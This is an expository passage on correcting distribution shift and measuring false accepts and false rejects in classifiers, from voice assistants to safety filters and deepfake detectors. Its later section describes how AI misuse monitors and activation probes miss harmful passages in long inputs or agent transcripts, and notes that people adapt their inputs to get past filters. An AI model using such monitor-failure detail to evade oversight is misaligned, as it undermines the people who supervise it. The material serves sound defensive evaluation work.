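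Corrected labels can also be probabilities instead of single categories, which helps with ambiguous requests. Suppose the teacher gives each "get me" request a 70 percent probability of concerning shopping, and 70 percent of them do. Labelling them all "shopping" trains the classifier to give that category a probability near 1, so it wrongly accepts the other 30 percent even at a threshold of 0.95. Discarding every label with less than 80 percent confidence would remove all these requests. Training on the probability of 0.7 avoids both problems. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) says that confidence cut-offs often work but that their theoretical justification is heuristic, and derives the bias they cause when researchers use the labels in a later regression.

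### Low-confidence selection

Le and colleagues tried another way to keep uncertain requests. When the model's confidence in its labelling of a request was below 0.7, they kept the request only if it was at most one edit away from a request the model had labelled with high confidence. Edits included changes to labels as well as words. For example, a confident label for "add milk to my basket" could support the same label for "add kefir to my basket".

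The experiment compared three sets of additions: confident requests, uncertain requests with such support, and both together. All three tests started from a model trained on a reduced amount of data. Adding the uncertain requests, alone or with the confident ones, improved performance in seven of ten categories. For daily briefings and one other category, the combined set beat a model trained on the full data. But confident requests worked best for music, performance on recipes got worse, and the overall error rates of the three sets were similar. The results therefore support including some uncertain requests, but don't show that they are better overall.

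The rule is also quite restrictive because, like the word-replacing generator, it mostly adds new words to familiar sentences. A single word can also change a sentence's meaning. If the model labels "turn the light off" as a request to turn it on, a confident and correct label for "turn the light on" would appear to support the wrong label.

### Checking a sample by hand

*Freeze, Prompt, and Adapt* (2025) tested models on graph data under covariate shift and found that raising the confidence cut-off consistently made the remaining pseudo-labels more accurate. Raising it hardly improved accuracy in the bottle factory. A team can't know in advance whether a higher cut-off will help in a new region, so it needs some human labels from that region to check.

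Suppose annotators check a random 200 of the 4,000 kitchen requests and find 20 wrong labels. The estimated error rate is then about 10 percent, give or take 4 points. The annotators can also check whether the model was less confident about those 20 than about the rest. If it was, removing requests below a confidence cut-off will help.

The team can also use the sample to see whether the errors are scattered or concentrated. In the example with a pocket of 600, about 30 of the 200 requests would mention the kitchen list, and all 20 errors would be among them. The team could relabel or discard those 600 requests and keep the other 3,400, which are all correctly labelled. Filtering this way is much more efficient than applying a stricter cut-off to the whole region, and it doesn't depend on the teacher's confidence.

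### Errors that grow from round to round

Many teams repeat the procedure every few months, and the retrained classifier may become the next teacher, so confirmation bias can grow with each round. In the pocket of 600, the first round leaves 400 wrong labels and 200 correct ones. If the next teacher always assigns the more common label, a second batch of 600 requests gets only wrong labels, and the share of wrong labels rises from 67 to 83 percent. A third batch raises it to 89 percent. The classifier also becomes more confident in the wrong answer, so a confidence cut-off of 0.8 would discard these requests after the first round but not after the second.

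*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) measured label accuracy over repeated rounds in which a model trained on its own answers to increasingly large problems. In one task, the model labelled long addition problems by combining the answers for shorter blocks of digits. The share of correct labels fell from 38.0 to 3.2 percent without a filter, but stayed above 96 percent in every round with one. When the task was to find the longest run in a sequence, accuracy without a filter fell only from 94.5 to 89.5 percent.

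The collapse in addition came only partly from the model learning its own mistakes. Longer numbers also have more blocks, so a digit is more likely to carry from one block to the next, and the unfiltered method got those cases wrong. A voice assistant's requests don't become harder in this regular way. But software can check the answer to a sum exactly, and no such check exists for whether a customer wanted to buy something.

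A team can slow this process by using a teacher that doesn't learn from the deployed classifier's labels. It can also record which labels came from a model and in which round. If a later check finds a cluster of wrong labels, the team can remove them from the training data instead of adding correct ones to outnumber them.

### Correct labels from the wrong source

Adding samples can do harm even if every label is correct. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, used records from 12 American hospitals to predict which intensive-care patients would die. Hospitals record whether a patient died, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain the results. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,500 of its patients and then tested the effect of adding patients from elsewhere.

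Adding data from one particular hospital raised the AUC by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third. Another test added data from three hospitals at once. The AUC was 0.842 with only the target hospital's own data, 0.855 after adding data from the three most similar hospitals, and 0.826 after adding data from the three least similar, although both additions were the same size. Adding a mixture from all the hospitals left it at 0.842. These differences are small for test sets of 400 patients, most of whom survived.

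Such losses occur partly because the same measurements can mean different things in different places. Death rates also varied, from 1.9 percent in one hospital to between 5 and 10 percent in others. A voice assistant team faces a similar risk if it fills the kitchen region with requests from another country or with sentences that paid volunteers read aloud. "Put it on the list" may be a shopping request for one group of speakers and a reminder for another, and each label would be correct for its group.

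To measure similarity, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell two hospitals' patients apart. The more easily it separated them, the worse a model trained at one hospital tended to perform at the other. The correlation was only −0.30, or about 9 percent of the variation, but differences in age, sex and race had no significant correlation with performance. Including the outcomes in the comparison made no difference, so a team could use the same test on unlabelled requests before paying for labels.

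The figures above come from logistic regression, but a neural network improved slightly at one hospital even when data was added from the three least similar hospitals. Shen and colleagues see this as consistent with the common belief that deep learning benefits more from extra data. Large language classifiers may therefore tolerate mixed sources better than logistic regression did.

The overall score can also improve while accuracy falls for a small group. At the hospital where adding data from the three most similar sources raised the AUC to 0.855, accuracy for the worst-off group of patients fell from 75 to 50 percent. The researchers suspect small samples caused the drop, and at another hospital the same strategy raised the worst group's accuracy from 58 to 83 percent.

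## Measuring the result by false accepts and false rejects

After retraining a classifier, a team has to test whether it has improved. Khaki and colleagues directly compared several remedies for distribution shift in a voice assistant, but their test measured only one of the two kinds of error.

### The retraining comparison at Amazon

They used a multi-task model that assigns each request to a domain, identifies the intent and picks out named entities. They compared its training data with one month of production data, then retrained the model in three ways: by adding new samples for patterns absent from the training data ("bias reduction"), by upsampling underrepresented examples, and by adding the production samples with the highest MMD. A larger model with access to offline signals supplied the pseudo-labels.

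The test set was held out from training and consisted only of false accepts.

| Model | FAR on the test set | Change relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.15% | – |
| Upsampling | 71.48% | −2.3% |
| New samples for absent patterns | 61.85% | −15.4% |
| Samples chosen by MMD | 59.68% | −18.4% |

Adding new samples lowered the FAR by 11 to 13 percentage points, while adding copies of old ones lowered it by less than 2. This fits the earlier argument that copies add no new wording. However, the paper does not report how many samples each method added, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference.

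The paper also doesn't report the size of this test set or any repeated training runs. About 130 test requests would be enough to rule out sampling error as the cause of the 11-point gap between the baseline and bias reduction. The 2-point gap between bias reduction and the MMD method would need about 3,900, or fewer if the two models mostly make the same mistakes. Even with that many, training with another random seed could reverse the order of these two methods. The results are decent evidence that new samples reduce false accepts more than copies do, but they don't establish that choosing samples by MMD is better than choosing them by cluster.

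### What a test set of false accepts leaves out

A model that rejects every request would have a FAR of 0 percent on this test set. A model that accepts half of the requests at random would have a FAR of 50 percent, which is lower than that of any of the four models in the table.

The set can't measure the false reject rate because it contains no requests that the model should accept. Khaki and colleagues write that their method improved the model "without an increase in false reject rate", but they give no figure and do not describe the data behind this statement. It could mean that the rate stayed the same on a million requests, or that a small test found no significant change. The missing evidence matters because requests wrongly pseudo-labelled "reject" can lower the false accept rate while raising the false reject rate.

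A test set of old false accepts leaves out inputs that the earlier model rejected correctly. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that a test set built from a model's failures can lose coverage of skills the model already has. If the retrained assistant starts to accept background speech that the old one ignored, this test set will not reveal it.

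Test sets like this, made of one model's errors, tend to favour any other model. Suppose a team trains the same model twice with different random seeds. Each version accepts 10 percent of the requests it should reject, and 70 percent of the first version's false accepts are also false accepts of the second. On a test set made of the first version's false accepts, the first has a FAR of 100 percent and the second 70 percent, although neither is better. The baseline at Amazon had a FAR of 73.15 percent, so the set can't consist only of the baseline's errors at the threshold used in the test. The paper does not say which model made the errors. If that model was very similar to the baseline, some of the improvement may come from this effect.

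*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured this bias with 18 language models. The study removed the test examples that one model found easy and ranked all the models on the rest. A model fell several places when the filtering had used that same pretrained model, unless it was one of the weakest. Human annotators also disagreed more often on the remaining examples. A set of false accepts will probably also contain some valid requests mislabeled as invalid, and a model that rejects them is wrongly scored as correct.

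*Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026), a study from Samsung, shows how much the choice of test set can matter. It added a layer to a voice assistant to recognise when the device woke up by mistake. The layer learns from users' reactions, such as cancelling or repeating a command. It cut the error rate by 54 percent on 180 held-out cases, but the assistant had got all of these wrong, so the rate started at 100 percent. On a wider set of 3,567 interactions, the largest cut was 24 percent, from 34.2 to 25.9 percent. Even that figure may be too high, because the wider set included cases that the layer had learned from.

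### Weighing one kind of error against the other

Suppose a classifier receives 90,000 valid requests, which it should accept, and 10,000 invalid ones, which it should reject. Retraining lowers the false accept rate from 10 to 6 percent but raises the false reject rate from 2 to 2.5 percent.

| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False accepts | 1,000 | 600 | −400 |
| False rejects | 1,800 | 2,250 | +450 |
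| All errors | 2,800 | 2,850 | +50 |

The new model makes more errors in total, even though the false accept rate has fallen by four percentage points and the false reject rate has risen by only half a point. A test on invalid requests alone would show 40 percent fewer errors.

The new model is better here if a false accept is more than 1.125 times as harmful as a false reject (450 / 400). According to *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (2021), a survey of the field, false accepts are typically significantly more harmful in practice. That is plausible for a voice-activated device, since a false accept could make it record a private conversation. The opposite holds in other applications, such as detecting whether a person or a machine has answered a phone call. *FEND* (Kumar, Agrawal and Sachdeva, 2026) treats mistaking a person for a machine as the most serious error in that task, because the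 caller may then hang up on the person.

The mix of requests matters just as much. If 90,000 of the 100,000 requests were invalid, the same changes in the two rates would remove 3,600 false accepts and add only 50 false rejects. A total error rate is therefore misleading if the test set has a different mix from production. In the Samsung study, one test set combined 100 clear, intentional requests with 1,309 accidental activations. At one threshold, the new layer lowered the FRR from 6 to 2 percent and raised the FAR from 44.7 to 56.8 percent, so total errors on that set rose from 41.9 to 53.0 percent. If 90 percent of activations had been intentional, total errors would have fallen from 9.9 to 7.5 percent. At these rates, the new layer reduces total errors only when more than about three quarters of activations are intentional. It is better to measure the two rates separately and combine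 them using the mix in production.

### Comparing models along a threshold curve

A lower FAR may also mean only that the new model is stricter. The team could have made the old model stricter by raising its threshold, without retraining it. To tell a better model from a stricter one, researchers compare the models at many thresholds. They score every labelled test request with each model, calculate the FAR and FRR at each threshold, and plot one rate against the other. The result is a detection error trade-off (DET) curve for each model, and a better model's curve lies closer to zero on both axes.

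Suppose the old and new models in the example have the following rates.

| Threshold | Old FAR | Old FRR | New FAR | New FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 15% | 1.5% | 9% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 2.0% | 6% | 2.5% |
| 0.6 | 7% | 2.5% | 4% | 3.2% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the new model's FAR is four points lower than the old model's, but three of those points come from the new model being stricter at that threshold. At an equal FRR of 2.5 percent, the old model's FAR is 7 percent and the new model's is 6 percent, so retraining accounts for an improvement of only one point. The table also shows that the new model works better with the threshold moved to 0.4, where it makes 900 false accepts and 1,800 false rejects on the 100,000 requests. That is 100 fewer errors than the old model made, whereas at 0.5 the new model makes 50 more.

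A curve can also rescue a model that looks worse at one threshold. In the Samsung test with clear requests, the layer increased total errors at a threshold of 0.85. But its FRR of 2 percent and FAR of 56.8 percent there are both lower than the old system's 3 and 74.6 percent at a threshold of 0.90. The layer had mostly made the system more lenient at the same threshold. (With only 100 clear requests, the difference between 2 and 3 percent is a single request.)

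Researchers can fix either error rate and compare models on the other. *Tiny-CRNN* (2021) counts false accepts at a fixed false reject rate (FRR) of 15 percent, on a test set of 0.9 million positive and 1.1 million negative examples. *HEiMDaL* (Kundu, Samragh Razlighi and colleagues, 2022) fixes false accepts at 12 per hour of dense speech for Apple's "hey Siri" detector, and reports an FRR of 0.45 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for the best earlier model. Wake-word researchers often count false accepts per hour because audio arrives as a continuous stream, with no natural number of requests to reject.

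Some papers summarise the curve by its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where FAR and FRR are the same. This is convenient, but that threshold can be far from the one a company would use. If two curves cross, one model is better for a strict system and the other for a lenient one, which the equal error rate doesn't show. *SELMA* (2025), which tests a language model for voice assistants, therefore also plots the whole curves. One of its models detected the trigger phrase better than the baseline at every operating point.

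The team has to choose the operating threshold on different data from the final test, or it will tend to pick one that happens to suit the test requests. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (2026) uses validation data to pick the threshold with the lowest FRR among those with a FAR of at most 1 percent, then applies it unchanged to the test data. Kumar and colleagues set the threshold for one of their detectors on half of their calls, allowing it to misjudge 5 percent of live people, and reported results on the other half. Their full system labeled 7 of the 241 live people in that half as machines, or 2.9 percent. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 5.9 percent.

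### The wake-word study and the false discovery rate

*Wakeword Detection under Distribution Shifts* compares models at equal FRR before and after adding data from a shifted distribution. Its measure of false accepts is the false discovery rate (FDR), the share of accepted inputs that the model should have rejected:

FDR = false accepts / (false accepts + correct accepts)

The FAR is the same number of false accepts divided by the number of inputs the model should reject. In the earlier shopping example, the FAR was 5 percent and the FDR was 33 percent. *AB/BA analysis* (Petegrosso, Baderdinni et al., 2022) describes the reverse case. If 90 percent of inputs contain the wake word and a model accepts everything, its FAR is 100 percent but its FDR is only 10 percent.

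The FDR depends on the mix of valid and invalid inputs, while the FAR does not as long as the invalid inputs stay the same. With 90,000 valid and 10,000 invalid requests, a FAR of 10 percent and an FRR of 2 percent give an FDR of 1.1 percent. With 10,000 valid and 90,000 invalid requests, the same two rates give an FDR of 48 percent. The FDR is popular for wake words because a company can compute it from accepted audio alone, which is often all it has.

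The researchers ran two experiments. The first covered changes over time in far-field audio, where people speak to a device across a room. The second covered the shift from far-field audio to mobile phones, which people usually hold close. In both, a teacher model labelled the new kind of audio without having trained on it, and the researchers discarded its uncertain labels.

| | Later far-field audio | Mobile phones |
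|---|---|---|
| Model size | 2 million parameters | 250,000 parameters |
| Human-labelled audio | 8,000 hours | 12,000 hours |
| Added machine-labelled audio | 200,000 hours | 16,000 hours |
| Change in FDR on the new distribution | −14.3% | −52% |
| Change in FDR on the original distribution | −5% | −20% |

All four changes are relative to the old model, which was trained only on the human-labelled audio, at equal FRR. Two models with the same FRR accept the same number of valid clips from a test set, so the one with the lower FDR makes fewer false accepts. If the old model accepted 900 valid clips and 100 invalid ones, a 14.3 percent reduction in FDR would bring the invalid ones down to about 84, and a 52 percent reduction to about 45. But the paper scales its curves to the old model and gives no absolute rates, so readers can't tell whether the old FDR was closer to 10 percent or 1 percent.

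This is a much fairer comparison than a test on false accepts alone, because the new models could not score better just by becoming stricter. They also improved on the original distribution, so part of the benefit probably came from having more audio, but the larger gains on the new distribution suggest that covering it also helped. The paper does not include a control that adds the same amount of machine-labelled audio from the original distribution, which would have shown how much the coverage helped. It also reports no repeated training runs, and the test sets for the phone experiment were small, at about 30 hours each.

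A smaller experiment in the same paper shows why the old test set should stay in use. It compared a model trained on 1,000 hours of human-labelled audio with models trained only on 1,000 hours of machine-labelled audio from the new distribution. The simplest machine-labelled version had an FDR 2 percent lower on the new distribution but 21 percent higher on the original one, an increase that testing only on new audio would have missed. Discarding some of the clips that the teacher labelled as containing the wake word, so that their share matched the human-labelled data, cut the increase on the original distribution to 3 percent and improved the reduction on the new one to 4 percent.

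### How many test requests are enough?

In the example with 100,000 requests, an FRR increase from 2 to 2.5 percent outweighed a large drop in the FAR. A test with 1,000 valid requests could easily miss that increase, which would raise the expected number of errors only from 20 to 25. The standard error of a 2 percent rate on such a test is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or 0.44 percentage points, which is almost as large as the increase. Finding no rise in the FRR on a test of this size would therefore be very weak evidence that it hadn't risen.

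Testing both models on the same requests helps, because most of their decisions will be identical and only the differences matter. McNemar's test is the standard method for this. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains that it compares fixes (the old model was wrong and the new one is right) with breaks (the reverse). If the models were equally good, fixes and breaks would be equally likely. Suppose the new model fixes 5 of the 1,000 valid requests and breaks 10. Fifteen flips of a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven 30 percent of the time, so the test can't confirm that false rejects increased.

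*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a simple formula for the smallest difference that a paired test will detect 80 percent of the time, at the usual 5 percent significance level:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(d / n)

Here n is the number of test requests and d is the share of them that the new model fixes or breaks. With d = 1.5 percent and n = 1,000, the result is 1.1 percentage points. Detecting a rise of half a point takes about 4,700 valid requests. Testing each model on a separate sample would take about 13,800 per model. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared the two approaches on 40 pairs of results from a public leaderboard of language models. The paired test needed fewer examples in every case, by a median factor of 2.15.

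The drop in the FAR from 10 to 6 percent is easier to detect. If the new model correctly rejects 6 percent of the invalid requests that the old model accepted, and accepts 2 percent that the old model rejected, with both percentages taken over all invalid requests, about 400 invalid requests are enough. A random sample of 5,250 requests would therefore be large enough for both rates, with about 4,725 valid requests and 525 invalid ones.

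If the team only wants to know which model is better, it can label fewer requests by running both models on all 100,000 and labeling only those on which they disagree. With the same shares of fixes and breaks, this would be 1,350 valid requests and 800 invalid ones, or 2,150 labels. The team would find 450 more false rejects and 400 fewer false accepts, with no sampling error for those 100,000 requests. It would not learn either model's FAR or FRR, because both models could be wrong on requests where they agree.

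Petegrosso and colleagues recommend labelling some requests where the models agree and some where they disagree when a team also needs the error rates. In their example, two wake-word models disagree on 10 percent of inputs, with an expected false positive rate of 20 percent on those inputs and 5 percent on the rest. The best plan uses 17 percent of the labels on disagreements. They calculate that this saves 24 percent of the labels, but they assume an overall false positive rate of 8 percent. Their own figures give an overall rate of 6.5 percent, which reduces the saving to about 8 percent. Concentrating on disagreements is therefore much more useful for comparing two models than for measuring one of them.

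### A protocol for the offline test

A team can combine these points into the following test.

1. Set aside recent production requests before any clustering or selection, and have people label them. Keep all of one customer's requests on the same side of the split.
2. Train three versions of the classifier: one on the old data, one with the targeted additions, and one with equally many production requests chosen at random. Label both sets of additions in the same way, and train each version with several random seeds.
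3. Choose the thresholds on separate validation data, for example by allowing every version the same FRR.
4. Measure the FAR and FRR on the new test set, both overall and in each region, and again on the old test set.
5. Compare the versions with a paired test, and accept the new classifier only if the improvement is larger than a margin fixed in advance.
6. Try the new classifier on a random share of live traffic.

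People have to label the test set because a teacher model would repeat the mistakes it made in the training labels. If the teacher labels "put milk on the kitchen list" as "not shopping" in both sets, the classifier learns the error and the test counts it as correct.

The random control shows whether a gain comes from targeting or just from adding recent data. The Amazon comparison did not distinguish these two causes. If random additions work as well as targeted ones, the team can skip the clustering next time.

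Measuring results by region takes extra labels, because a random sample of 5,250 requests contains only about 50 from a region with 1 percent of traffic. The team can label more requests from small regions as long as it weights the results by share of traffic when it computes the overall error rate. For example, if it labels 2,000 kitchen requests and 2,000 from other regions, and the kitchen makes up 12 percent of traffic, the overall error rate is 0.12 times the kitchen rate plus 0.88 times the rate for the other regions. The team can compute the overall FAR the same way using the kitchen's share of invalid requests, and the overall FRR using its share of valid requests.

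The team needs several training seeds for each version because McNemar's test compares two particular trained models. It can show that one is better on this kind of request, but not that the method behind it would produce a better model again. If the targeted version beats the random one by a point on average, but each version varies by two points between seeds, the team has little evidence that the targeted method is better.

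The margin in step 5 protects against small gains that vanish on new data. In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) simulated updates to prediction models on several collections of datasets and accepted every update that improved the validation score. Between 12.5 and 25.6 percent of the accepted updates were no better than the old model on fresh data. That share was between 38 and 64 percent when the validation gain was half a point or less, and at most 4 percent when the gain was more than 2 points.

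These failures occur partly because teams use the same data to choose the best candidate and to judge it. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) measures the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks for language models. On average, the model that came first on a random half of the tasks scored about 2 points lower on the other half. A team that trains twelve versions and reports the best one should expect a similar drop. *BRIDGE* reduces the problem by choosing an update on two thirds of the data and judging it on the remaining third, with each third held out in turn. It accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain (the lower end of a bootstrap interval) exceeds a minimum. With this rule, no more than 1.7 percent of the accepted updates were false improvements. However, a strict rule will also reject some updates that would have helped a little.

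### Testing on live traffic

Wake-word logs leave out audio that earlier detectors rejected, so an offline test on those logs can't show whether a new detector catches speech that the old ones missed. A normal live trial, in which half of the customers get the new model, has the same problem because neither model's log includes its false rejects.

Petegrosso and colleagues found a way around this at Amazon. They randomly assign customers to detector A or B, then run B offline on the audio that A accepted, and A on the audio that B accepted. Suppose B accepts 90 percent of the valid clips in A's log, and A accepts 80 percent of the valid clips in B's log. B's recall, which is 1 minus its FRR, is then 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125 times A's. This works because both percentages have the same numerator, the valid clips that both detectors accept. The denominator is the valid clips A accepts for the first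 percentage and the valid clips B accepts for the second, so dividing the first by the second gives the ratio of B's recall to A's. The method assumes that the two groups of customers produce similar audio, and it can't measure how many valid clips both detectors miss.

Two live trials compared a new detector with an old one, each at a different threshold, using about 5,000 labelled clips per model. At the stricter threshold, the new detector's recall was 5 percent lower than the old one's, and its false positive rate was 43 percent lower. At the more lenient threshold, its recall was 7 percent higher and its false positive rate was 33 percent higher. Since recall can't exceed 100 percent, the 7 percent increase implies that the old detector had missed at least 6.5 percent of valid clips. Neither trial alone could show whether the new detector was better or just stricter or more lenient,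 so comparing detectors at equal false reject rates matters in live tests too.

In another deployment, the offline test underestimated the improvement because it consisted of audio that older detectors had accepted. At an equal false positive rate, recall improved by 3 percent in the offline test and 16 percent in the live comparison. At equal recall, false positives fell by 50 percent offline and 79 percent live. A test set that overrepresents an old model's errors, as in the Amazon retraining comparison, can overestimate the improvement.

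Live data also need a different statistical test, because one user's requests resemble each other. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, showed this with logs from 1,136 users of a business-analysis assistant. They split the users at random into two halves 4,000 times. Both halves had used the same version, so any difference a test found was a false alarm. A test that treated every exchange as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98 percent of the splits. Ren and Ahn switched to a test that treats each user as a unit, partly because a few heavy users can shift a rate. After they calibrated its thresholds on half of the splits, it raised a false alarm in 4.5 percent of the others.

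With that much traffic, the corrected test could detect only large problems. The rate at which the assistant failed to deliver an answer had to rise by 3.2 percentage points before the test detected the change 80 percent of the time. People tend to try again after a false reject, but the share of repeated requests had to rise by 18 points to be detected as reliably. In the logs, users repeated themselves after 51.5 percent of failures and 12.6 percent of successes. If customers of a voice assistant behave similarly, a half-point increase in the false reject rate would raise the share of repeated requests by only about 0.2 points. A live trial of this size could reveal a serious fault in the new classifier, but the team would need labelled requests to detect a half-point increase.

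## Use in safety filters and deepfake detectors

A safety filter is a classifier that screens requests or responses for misuse, such as help with a cyberattack. Filling gaps in its training data is harder than for a voice assistant, because harmful inputs are rare and people change their behaviour to get past the filter. The two kinds of error also have very different consequences. The FAR is the share of harmful inputs the filter lets through, and the FRR is the share of harmless inputs it blocks, an error often called over-refusal.

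### Finding rare harm

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes an early moderation filter at OpenAI. In a sample of user prompts, only 0.04 percent involved self-harm and 0.017 percent contained hateful threats. A set of 5,000 production requests would therefore contain about two that involve self-harm, too few to form a cluster.

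Cluster weights would also be misleading, because filters usually train on a much higher share of harmful examples than they receive in production. Harmful clusters therefore have weights near zero, and matching production would mean discarding almost all of their examples. It makes more sense to compare the mix of topics separately for harmful and harmless inputs.

Markov and colleagues used active learning to choose which production prompts to label. They scored a large random sample with the current filter, then sent annotators three groups: a random selection, prompts with high scores, and prompts with scores near 0.5. Only the random selection can include harmful prompts to which the filter gave low scores.

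They tested this over three rounds, each time choosing about 2,000 prompts from 500,000. About 40 percent of the prompts chosen this way were harmful, compared with 3.4 percent of prompts chosen at random. For hateful threats, the share was 0.67 percent instead of 0.03 percent, or about 13 examples in 2,000 instead of fewer than one. The filter also improved more in every category than it did with random selection.

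Another experiment compared sources of training data. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve on production prompts. A perfect filter scores 1, and random guessing scores close to 0 when harmful prompts are rare.

| Training data | Hateful content | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.063 |
| Plus 69,000 curated synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.086 |
| Plus 60,000 labelled production examples | 0.843 | 0.621 |

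The two additions were similar in size, so size alone can't explain why the production examples helped so much more with self-harm. In a separate test, adding a large amount of synthetic text with unchecked labels made the filter worse. OpenAI has since described LASER, a method that combines simple classifiers over embeddings with reasoning models to find useful conversations for safety evaluation.

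### What each kind of error costs

Suppose a filter screens a million prompts, 400 of them harmful. If it misses 10 percent of the harmful prompts and blocks 1 percent of the others, it stops 360 harmful prompts and almost 10,000 harmless ones. A filter can therefore be unusable even if it blocks only a small share of harmless prompts. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that an earlier Anthropic filter refused 0.38 percent of production traffic, which limited its use. In a trial on live traffic, its successor flagged 0.05 percent.

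In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose the threshold for a Google DeepMind monitor that looks for cyberattack requests by minimising a weighted average of error rates. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions. A one-point rise in the rate of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as a ten-point rise in the rate of missed attacks. If 400 prompts in a million were attacks, those rises would amount to about 10,000 false alarms and 40 missed attacks, so each missed attack would still count as much as 250 false alarms.

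### Long inputs and agent transcripts

Kramár and colleagues' monitor is an activation probe, a small classifier that takes as input a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a request. The probe adds little computation because the model produces these numbers anyway. The researchers trained most of their probes on short inputs, then tested them on inputs of up to about a million tokens. The table includes two language models that the researchers prompted to do the same task.

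| Monitor | Training inputs | Attacks missed in long inputs | False alarms on long ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | Short | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe | Short and long | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Rolling-window probe | Short | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None (prompted) | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | None (prompted) | 55.4% | 0.2% |

Adding long examples removed almost all the misses. The probes were not compared at equal FRR, but the weighted error over all the test sets also fell, from 3.53 to 2.38 percent. Training took 22 times as much compute. The rolling-window probe did nearly as well without any long examples. The attention probe averages evidence over the whole input, which dilutes a short harmful passage, while the rolling-window probe uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. A model can therefore fail in an underrepresented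 region because of its design, and changing the design may take less compute than training on new data.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of coverage more directly in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. Their probe at Reflection AI monitors agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. They compared a training set of 325,469 labelled passages from synthetic transcripts with one of 316,228 from a mixture of synthetic, deployment and vendor transcripts. They scored detection at false alarm rates of up to 10 percent, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1.

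The mixed set raised the score on deployment and vendor transcripts from 0.698 to 0.836, while the score on synthetic transcripts fell only from 0.937 to 0.930. Two other types of probe also improved on the deployment and vendor transcripts. The mixed set was slightly smaller, so the gain can't come from more passages, although the sets may have differed in length and in their share of harmful passages.

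The final probe was trained on about a million passages, and more than half of its transcripts came from deployment. At a threshold meant to flag 5 percent of harmless transcripts, it missed 7.5 percent of harmful deployment transcripts and flagged 6.9 percent of harmless ones. For synthetic transcripts, it missed 2.2 percent of harmful ones and flagged 2.5 percent of harmless ones. Deployment transcripts remained harder to classify even though they were well represented. A language model assigned all the labels, including those in the test set, so some of the apparent errors may be labelling mistakes.

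### Missing combinations and languages

A training set can also lack a combination of features even when it contains each feature separately. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a filter that reads a language model's response as it is generated and stops the response if it becomes harmful. In the first training set of 478,532 responses, 97.8 percent of the harmful responses were harmful from the first word. The filter learned to classify the user's prompt instead of the response. When tested on pairs of safe and harmful responses to the same prompt, it classified both correctly in only 13.9 percent of pairs.

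The training set covered the topics well, so counting topics would not have revealed this gap. The team added 106,043 responses designed around the filter's errors, including many that start safely and turn harmful later. After they averaged the weights of the old and retrained models, the average F1 score on six English benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell by 38 percent. They also tuned the decision rule on these benchmarks, but the score was still 83.3 on halves of the benchmarks held out from that tuning.

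Language is a more obvious gap. Only about 5 percent of the training examples for OpenAI's 2022 filter were in languages other than English, and Markov and colleagues had not rigorously tested it on them. *CREST* (2025) avoids collecting data for every language. It groups 100 languages, picks one or two with plentiful resources from each group, 13 in total, and translates the training data into them. The method relies on the filter applying what it learns in one language to others in the same group.

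Lenin and colleagues also trained a multilingual version on about a million conversations in 17 languages. Its F1 score on a multilingual benchmark was 83.1, compared with 78.1 for the next best filter. The training set and the benchmark come from the same research project, which probably raised its score. An overall score can hide large differences between languages, so *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports the two error rates separately for each language.

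A filter that screens a language model's responses faces another source of shift, because its inputs change whenever someone updates the model. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) fine-tuned a small multilingual model on harmless data. The share of its Korean answers that a filter flagged rose from 5.2 to 17.9 percent, with no detectable change in English. Four native speakers read the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Three detected an increase in harm, but it was only about 40 to 75 percent as large as the filter indicated. A team that added Korean training samples labeled by the filter itself could therefore teach it to block harmless answers.

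### Measuring drift in deepfake speech

Speech deepfake detectors, which distinguish synthetic voices from real ones, keep encountering fakes from new speech generators. In *Towards Data Drift Monitoring for Speech Deepfake Detection*, Wang, Ge and Yamagishi (2025) measured how much new fakes differed from a 2019 reference set. They took embeddings from the detector, compared the distributions of old and new fakes along each dimension, and added up the differences. Fakes from newer generators tended to drift further, but drift did not always cause errors. In one test, the largest detector separated real from fake speech perfectly for all 12 generators, even though fakes from the newer ones had drifted more.

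Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, check each recording separately, without needing to know whether it is fake. They calculate its distance from the genuine recordings in the training data, and again from the fake ones:

d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here z is the recording's embedding, μ is the average embedding of the reference recordings, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how they vary. A deviation counts for more in directions where the reference recordings hardly vary. The researchers adjust Σ so that nearly constant directions don't dominate the result. A recording is close to a reference if its distance falls within the range that covers 95 percent of that reference's own recordings.

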